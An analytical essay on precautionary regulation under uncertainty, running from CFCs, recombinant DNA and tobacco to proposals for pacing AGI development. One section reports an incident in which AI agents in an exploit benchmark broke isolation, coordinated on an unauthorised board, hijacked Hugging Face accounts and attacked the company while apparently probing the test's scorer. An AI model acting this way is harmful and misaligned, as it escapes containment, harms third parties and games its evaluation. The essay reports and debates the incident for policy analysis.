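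We can't settle whom to trust by track record either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of telling from the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, that the first is better. The number is so large because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, somewhat over a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a thousand questions about events like human extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over, so the lack of a reference class is a more serious objection than the number of forecasts needed.

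Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that refusing to state odds does not free anyone from them. At L = 0.6, a government that lets farmers use the pesticide acts as if the probability of harm were below 5 percent, and one that bans it temporarily acts as if it were higher. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage turned this thought into a theory, according to which anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if they had assigned probabilities to events. (This is the same Savage who proposed minimax regret.)

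The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People already use words such as "unlikely" for unique events, and a percentage conveys the same judgement more precisely. A speaker can give an estimate of 50 percent without claiming to be well informed. She may be describing a fair coin or something she knows nothing about, and listeners can ask which. Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, though he adds that nobody is in that position. But that figure would depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the pesticide and treats "harmless" and "harmful" as equally likely gets 50 percent for harm. If she instead treats "harmless", "harmful to people" and "harmful to wildlife" as equally likely, she gets two thirds.

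In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that its users' collective estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022. Some commentators were still saying then that Russia would not invade, but it did on 24 February. This example is better evidence for forecasting wars, which have many precedents, than for forecasting extinction.

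One of her examples is a better argument for using numbers, though she doesn't intend it as one. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance of a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand makes the current risk at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead, nobody could have caught the mistake.

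A choice usually commits a person to a range of odds, such as "below 5 percent", rather than a number, and some choices don't fit any odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think the probability of black is below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think the probability of black is above one third. Savage's followers regard this as a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to prefer bets with known chances, and Gollier and Treich list this preference among the effects that may support precaution.

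Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a committed Bayesian, says in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that people should not always make up a number, apply decision theory to it, and act on the result.

The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to companies using such forecasts. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a probability that the governments cannot justify to those people. This objection is a political principle, so a proof about consistent choices doesn't refute it. However, a government that doesn't restrict AI also exposes people to a risk that many of them consider unacceptable, and it cannot prove to them that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but someone who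 thinks governments owe people protection as well as liberty may reasonably disagree.

Their own policy advice relies on forecasting. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. It is hard to see how they could know even whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk without a view of how AI is likely to develop, and there is no reference class for that either. Their advice to prefer policies that work for a range of estimates is more convincing, as the pesticide example shows. At L = 0.6, the decision was the same whether the chance of harm was 10 percent or 50 percent.

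But some disagreements are too wide for this. If the pesticide could do £1,000 million of damage and L were still 0.6, the temporary ban would be better than waiting at any probability above 0.5 percent. The tournament's two medians, 3 percent and 0.38 percent, are on opposite sides of that threshold. And if people regard extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Treating extinction as infinitely bad also has the problem Sunstein describes, since a restriction might itself slightly raise the chance of extinction.

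### Facts that every method needs

All of these methods require descriptive knowledge. Someone who uses minimax regret or maximin doesn't need the probability of harm, but still needs to know which policies are available, what each would cost, and how much harm the pesticide could do. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* rejects expected-value calculations and recommends proposing several actions, criticising them, and choosing the one that best survives. Those criticisms will presumably include claims about effects, such as "that ban would push farmers to a worse pesticide".

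L is often easier to learn than the probability of harm, because L depends on how people distribute and use the technology. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can switch it off. The two models might be equally likely to cause harm, but L would usually be higher for the published one. An official could know this without understanding how either model works.

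The methods are least useful when people have not thought of the outcome that matters. Suppose a government had used them in 1930 to decide about CFCs. Its table would probably have had columns for poisoning and fire, the known dangers of refrigerants, and CFCs would have done well in both. Expected cost, minimax regret and maximin would all have favoured CFCs, because the table had no column for damage to the ozone layer. Robust decision making would not have helped either, since analysts can vary only the factors they have put in the model.

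One could add a column for "something else" and give it a probability, but nobody could fill in the losses. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who discover a new outcome should keep the old probabilities in the same proportions. If "harmful" had 20 percent and "harmless" 80, and the new outcome gets 10 percent, the first two become 18 and 72. The rule applies only after the discovery, so it doesn't help people prepare for it.

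L helps somewhat even here. The European Environment Agency's point that the persistence of CFCs was a warning sign implies that regulators could have estimated L for a harm they had not imagined. A high L would have been a reason to introduce CFCs slowly and pay for research on where they went. It would hardly have justified a ban in 1930, when refrigerators that leaked toxic gases were killing people in their homes.

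## What happened when rules came before the science was settled?

In 1974, scientists warned of two harms that nobody had observed. In June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. In July a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Officials acted on both warnings before the science was settled. The chemists turned out to be right, but as far as anyone can tell, the experiments that worried the biologists posed almost no danger.

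### CFCs and the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs were stable enough to drift up to that height, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could study these reactions in a laboratory, but nobody had measured any loss in the ozone layer itself.

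DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and in March 1978 American agencies banned them in most aerosol sprays, then their largest use in the country. The ban cost little, because manufacturers could use butane or a hand pump instead.

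Over the next few years the case for the ban first grew stronger and then weaker. In 1976 the Academy estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7 percent of its ozone if emissions continued. It raised that estimate to 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. A government that adjusted its rules to every new estimate might have lifted the ban in 1984.

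In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suggested that the cause was the solar cycle or changes in the winds.

The diplomats negotiating limits on CFCs largely set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on the older theory that chlorine would build up and slowly thin the ozone layer everywhere. They agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying from Chile into the hole to find its cause. Two weeks later the researchers announced preliminary results that pointed to chlorine.

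Under the protocol, industrialised countries had to return their use of CFCs to its 1986 level and halve it by 1999. This was too weak, since chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. But the treaty also had a procedure for changing the cuts:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, starting in 1990.
2. The member governments consider whether the cuts are still adequate.
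3. If they cannot reach consensus on a chemical that the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits. In the original treaty, that majority had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption.
4. The new limits bind every member, without another round of ratification.

In 1990 the governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because in 1987 they had agreed on a procedure for responding to new evidence, while leaving the response itself open. Adding a new chemical is slower, because each country must ratify an amendment.

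DuPont's promise had no such procedure. The company had never specified what evidence would count as credible, so for 14 years it could decide that for itself. Early in March 1988, its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and the company announced that it would stop.

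Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Some substitutes for CFCs were strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the 1987 treaty to reduce those as well.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to continue after another biologist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the problem grew when Herbert Boyer presented a method at a 1973 meeting that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Many laboratories could now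 do what Berg had decided against, and scientists at the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. According to Baltimore (2022), a biologist who helped to organise the response, the Academy was slow to reply, and Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee himself.

The committee published its call for a voluntary pause in July 1974. Grace found that every laboratory complied, including those whose scientists disagreed. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and physicians met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and graded experiments by how risky they seemed. They ruled out the most dangerous kinds and allowed the rest with precautions matched to the risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of *E. coli* that could not survive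 outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in biology, issued guidelines on this model and made them a condition of funding.

The people at Asilomar knew very little about the hazard, and most of them probably lacked the expertise in infectious disease needed to assess it. Grace reports that some argued from natural selection that artificial organisms would be too feeble to spread, while others imagined what might happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide. Many thought a disaster very unlikely. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but later voted against the meeting's recommendations.

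The pause lasted about seven months, but the guidelines held up some work for years. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. They came home with rat insulin DNA because their samples had been contaminated. That same year, scientists working with the new company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin. They had built the gene from chemicals, and the restrictions on human DNA did not cover synthetic genes. Grace counts better safety habits among the benefits of the guidelines. Scientists from other fields had been moving into the work with no training in handling microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn.

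The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s. Part of the evidence for relaxing them came from research that officials had commissioned because of the controversy. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a team that put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, though critics disputed how far this result applied to other viruses. The team did not publish the result until March 1979, partly because the test itself required a high-security laboratory.

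Other evidence had little to do with the guidelines. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes are often interrupted by stretches of other DNA. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so they were less likely than people had feared to make a working animal protein by accident. Meanwhile laboratories did thousands of experiments and nobody fell ill, although a good record under containment doesn't prove that containment was unnecessary. The laboratories could gain this experience only because the guidelines allowed most research to continue.

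Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Precautions against an unlikely epidemic can be sensible even if it never comes, just as insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns down. It is less clear whether the guidelines would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace notes that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than people believed. She also considers a case in which organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay one that destroys civilisation by only about a month.

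Grace also doubts that the participants would have been willing to stop much of their own research. Several noticed that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Many wanted to avoid government regulation. On the last evening, a law professor explained who might be liable if someone was harmed, and Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day.

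### Szilárd's secrecy

Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. In the same year she examined the physicist Leó Szilárd, a refugee from the Nazis who had tried to keep nuclear research secret. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilárd began thinking in 1933 about how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a neutron could make an atom emit two neutrons, each of those might set off another atom, and the number would keep doubling. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, although he didn't know which element would behave this way and nobody discovered the splitting of uranium until the end of 1938. By 1936, according to the research group AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret.

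MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings and cautions that nobody had independently checked her conclusions. Szilárd correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military. He then persuaded other physicists to withhold important results, but that effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that uranium releases. After that paper appeared, several powers started weapons programmes. Szilárd probably slowed the German programme, although it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

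Szilárd understood the danger better than the biologists at Asilomar understood theirs, yet he achieved less. He asked physicists to keep quiet indefinitely, just before a war and with no funding body to support him, and one person publishing would be enough to end the secrecy. The biologists asked for a pause only until a conference that was already being planned.

### Tobacco and the demand for proof

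With cigarettes, good evidence came long before most of the rules. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who later asked how much evidence different measures need, compared 649 male patients with lung cancer to 649 without it. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. An American study found similar results that year, and the experiments with tobacco tar on mice followed in 1953. By 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council and the American Surgeon General had both said smoking was a cause of lung cancer.

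The statistician Ronald Fisher, himself a smoker, objected that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *k*. If a share *p* of smokers and a share *q* of non-smokers carry it, then smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

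(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*k* − 1)).

If smokers are more likely to carry the gene, this ratio is always less than *p*/*q*, however large *k* is. Smokers were dying of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among them. If 10 percent of non-smokers carried it, more than 90 percent of smokers would have to. Nobody had found such a gene, and the argument didn't depend on knowing how smoke causes a tumour.

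In January 1954, tobacco companies published a statement in over 400 American newspapers saying that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promising to pay for research. The best proof would have been a trial in which researchers made randomly chosen people smoke for decades, which no one could ethically run. Researchers didn't find a detailed mechanism until 1996, when they showed that a chemical in smoke damages a particular gene at the same points where lung tumours often have mutations. A government that insisted on that kind of understanding before regulating smoking would have waited 46 years after the first Doll and Hill study.

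The United States acted sooner, but slowly. The Surgeon General published a full review of the evidence in 1964. Congress then required cigarette packets to state, from 1966, that smoking "may be hazardous", and for several years it barred other authorities from requiring stronger warnings. Cigarette advertising on television and radio ended in 1971. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had written in 1969, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major tobacco companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

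It is hard to say how many years of delay came from the demand for proof, because smokers also enjoyed cigarettes, governments taxed them, and politicians from tobacco-growing states had votes in Congress. But the tobacco companies benefited from keeping the question open, and their research money helped them do so, much as Kehoe's research had helped the makers of leaded petrol. When the people who profit from a product decide what counts as enough understanding, they can keep raising the standard.

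### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that history also contains many rules against imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested this in a chapter for the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies, in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation, and they found 88. To count one as a genuine false alarm, they required that a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and that later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on the scientific journals. They sorted the cases like this:

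| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is inconclusive | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between", and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precautions. The four cases they accepted as false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, and the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu.

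The swine flu campaign did the most harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. Every known new strain had led to a major epidemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The idea had a serious drawback, because influenza could arrive before enough people were vaccinated. In 1957 it had arrived early, when people had received only about a quarter of the available doses.

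About 40 million Americans had the injection before officials stopped the campaign because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 200 to 400 vaccinated people would have had the disease, rather than the fewer than 40 expected without the vaccine. Swine flu did not return that winter. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, and they may be right. But storing the vaccine would have let officials delay injections, which can't be reversed, and still use it later if needed.

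Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later learned that the cancer arose through a process that appears not to matter in humans, and Congress removed the requirement in 2000. The rat experiments were sound, but until researchers understood this process, they had no good way to tell whether the results applied to people.

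Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm leaves out some real drawbacks of precaution. It excludes cases where companies or the public overreacted without a government order, such as the withdrawal of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. It also excludes rules that were far too strict for a small but real risk, because they say judging whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective. That is true, but such rules are a large part of what critics complain about.

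Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. For example, he says the study counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published the full list so others could check it.

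The standard of proof also affects the result, because an uncertain case can't be a false alarm under their definition, and it is very hard to show that something is harmless. They note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms raises the share of false alarms from 1 in 22 to 1 in 8.

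Neither figure measures how often precautionary rules turn out to be needless. Calculating that rate would require a list of all such rules, not just those that critics had attacked. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA seem to meet the definition but are not among the 88. If the search missed such a famous example, it probably missed less famous ones too.

### Why remembered cases mislead

The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) describes the agency's first collection as a selection of hazards, all of them cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered for it. A collection chosen this way can't show how often early warnings are wrong. Suppose scientists give 100 early warnings, ten of which are right, and governments ignore them all. A historian who starts from the ten disasters will find an early warning for each. He may conclude that governments should always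 listen, because he never sees the 90 warnings that were wrong.

Successful precautions are also easy to overlook. Nobody can point to a person who would have had skin cancer without the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations figure comes from comparing the actual world with a model of one in which people kept using CFCs. Sometimes no such model exists, as with the enormous sums governments and companies spent before 2000 repairing computers that might misread 2000 as 1900. Few systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

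Even a case's reputation can be wrong. Grace chose Szilárd and Asilomar because people cited them as successes, but she found that Szilárd's secrecy had mostly failed and that the Asilomar scientists had guarded against a danger that barely existed. This matters for AI because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical cases as evidence for policy while the science is immature, and people on several sides of the AI debate now cite tobacco. A single case can show that something is possible, such as a treaty that governments tighten as they learn more, but it is weak evidence of how often early rules turn out well.

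### What the successful early rules had in common

The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol reduced a real harm, and the DNA guidelines reassured the public with modest drawbacks, although there was little to fear. Each of these rules applied to something that inspectors or colleagues could easily recognise, such as a chemical on a list or a type of experiment. Each also let people get most of what they wanted. They could still buy deodorant, and biologists could still join DNA, usually in a better laboratory.

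The NIH and the members of the Montreal Protocol could also enforce their rules, whereas Szilárd could only try to persuade people. The NIH could refuse to fund a laboratory, and members of the Protocol had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. There were also relatively few CFC manufacturers to monitor.

The protocol and the DNA guidelines both came with plans for revision and with people whose job was to collect evidence. A review date alone achieves less. Congress renewed its saccharin law several times, but the warning stayed until scientists understood why rats responded differently from people. Reviews can also weaken a rule at the wrong time, which might have happened if American agencies had reconsidered the aerosol ban in 1984. The ban survived partly because by then it cost almost nothing to keep.

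These similarities may be better evidence of when governments are willing to try an early rule than of how to write a good one. American agencies banned CFCs in spray cans, where butane could replace them, but did not restrict them in refrigerators for another decade.

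## Do proposals for AGI go further than what is known about it?

Nobody has a test for AGI comparable to the chemical test that distinguishes a CFC from butane, but people have been drafting rules for it. In 2024 the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, published a survey in which experts rated possible requirements for AGI. One was for built-in software that would pause the system when it did something not anticipated in its "utility function". A utility function is a formula for how good each outcome is. The leading AI systems of 2024 were language models, and their developers hadn't given them a formula of this kind that an inspector could consult, so the requirement was for a component of a machine that nobody had described.

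Critics similarly argue that AGI proposals in general go too far, because people know too little about what AGI is, when it will come and how it will behave to say what to do about it. Whether this is fair depends on how much of that knowledge a proposal needs.

### Rival definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, whether AGI exists depends partly on the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once people automate a task, its value tends to fall and workers move to other tasks. This changes which work counts as valuable, so the threshold for AGI moves further away as automation advances.

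In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a different definition: the systems to worry about are at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. A highly intelligent system that acts only when asked would not qualify.

Tests have not settled the matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the goal itself. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a percent. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that managed the model's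 context with OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

That refusal seems reasonable, since a system might master unfamiliar games and still be unable to run a company's accounts for a year. But the refusal leaves legislators without a definition they can use. Anyone who wants to ban AGI has to base the ban on something officials can measure, such as computing power, and then show that the measure corresponds to the danger.

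### Forecasts of its arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in spring 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. In July, Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on predictions from about 1,900 people.

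The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50 percent chance only some years later.

The two groups were also forecasting different things. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks about a system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could meet the Metaculus conditions but not the institute's, for example if it were only a mediocre barrister. The different definitions therefore account for some of the 18-year gap, though probably not all of it.

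Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is hard to avoid. Forecasters need outcomes that nobody can dispute afterwards, so they choose narrow ones. In another Metaculus question, "human-machine intelligence parity" meant doing well on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040, but an employer can learn very little from that forecast. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

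A proposal that works only if AGI comes by 2032, or only if it doesn't, relies on something nobody knows. Assuming a serious chance of AGI within a few decades is much safer, since the experts, the superforecasters and the Metaculus users all accept that there is one.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Until 2026, claims about how very capable AI systems would behave outside human control rested mostly on theory and small experiments. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the company's first account, which says that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests. The models worked as agents, taking many steps with software tools. According to the account, they found an unknown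 flaw in a piece of network software and gained higher access rights until they reached a machine connected to the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the benchmark.

In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers, so the best available explanation of their behaviour had changed in about a month.

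The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries a later Reuters report on Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who checked his evidence saw no sign that this probing had led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing. OpenAI said it had disclosed the May event, and it had already conceded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

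People know a good deal about what the agents did, but they disagree about how to describe it. The outside researchers cited in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times in *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its products were by calling them dangerous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside the company. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to the humanlike language.

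Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these investigators may end up building OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on what the models did rather than on what managers decided.

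The remedy depends on which description of the attack we choose. If the cause was a company testing hacking tools behind weak barriers, the remedies are liability and better security, which don't require a theory of AI. If the usual ways of training agents tend to produce systems that chase a score by any available means, better barriers at one company will not be enough. The evidence fits both descriptions, because no one at OpenAI planned the message board and no one there acted in time on what happened in May. Nguyen and colleagues may well be right about who should answer for the attack, but a regulator still has to ask about the models to find out whether it will happen again elsewhere.

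### What the main proposals need to be true

Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI. According to the website for his essay, Keep the Future Human, unchecked development "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement". He proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. People could decide to go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

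Aguirre goes beyond what is known when he claims that AI will almost inevitably replace people, but his proposal doesn't require so strong a claim. In the pesticide example, a temporary ban was justified at any probability of harm above 5 percent, because most of the damage would have been permanent. If AI systems that replaced people could not be removed, and governments could later lift their limits on AI, a fairly modest probability of replacement might justify imposing those limits. It is harder to defend the claim that governments can agree on the limits and detect anyone who breaks them.

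Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks for less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He believes that AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

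- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The claim about speed is in dispute. In September Anthropic published a chart showing that the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. A year earlier, people had expected software output to grow enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but he says they release software only moderately faster. He also noted that the chart's highest level of automation was still at zero.

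Amodei's plan also depends on what people would do with the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period could barely act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He says researchers can learn far more from today's models. This is the argument that we learn about a technology by using it, applied to the timing of a pause. It is plausible, but his belief that another year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk is only a judgement. Researchers could also have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to isolate agents and inspect companies, which does not require a dangerous model.

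In November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for systems that can fully build their own successors. Amodei still rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. That is a serious gap, because this belief is much of what separates his proposal from Aguirre's. Mowshowitz adds that the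 evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, since companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Whether governments will cooperate is also an open question. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a limit on the speed of AI development.

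More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a shorter statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. This is more limited than the demand to slow down described in CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, one can support such an effort without wanting any change of pace now. The Decoder quotes signatories who disagree about nearly everything else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic.

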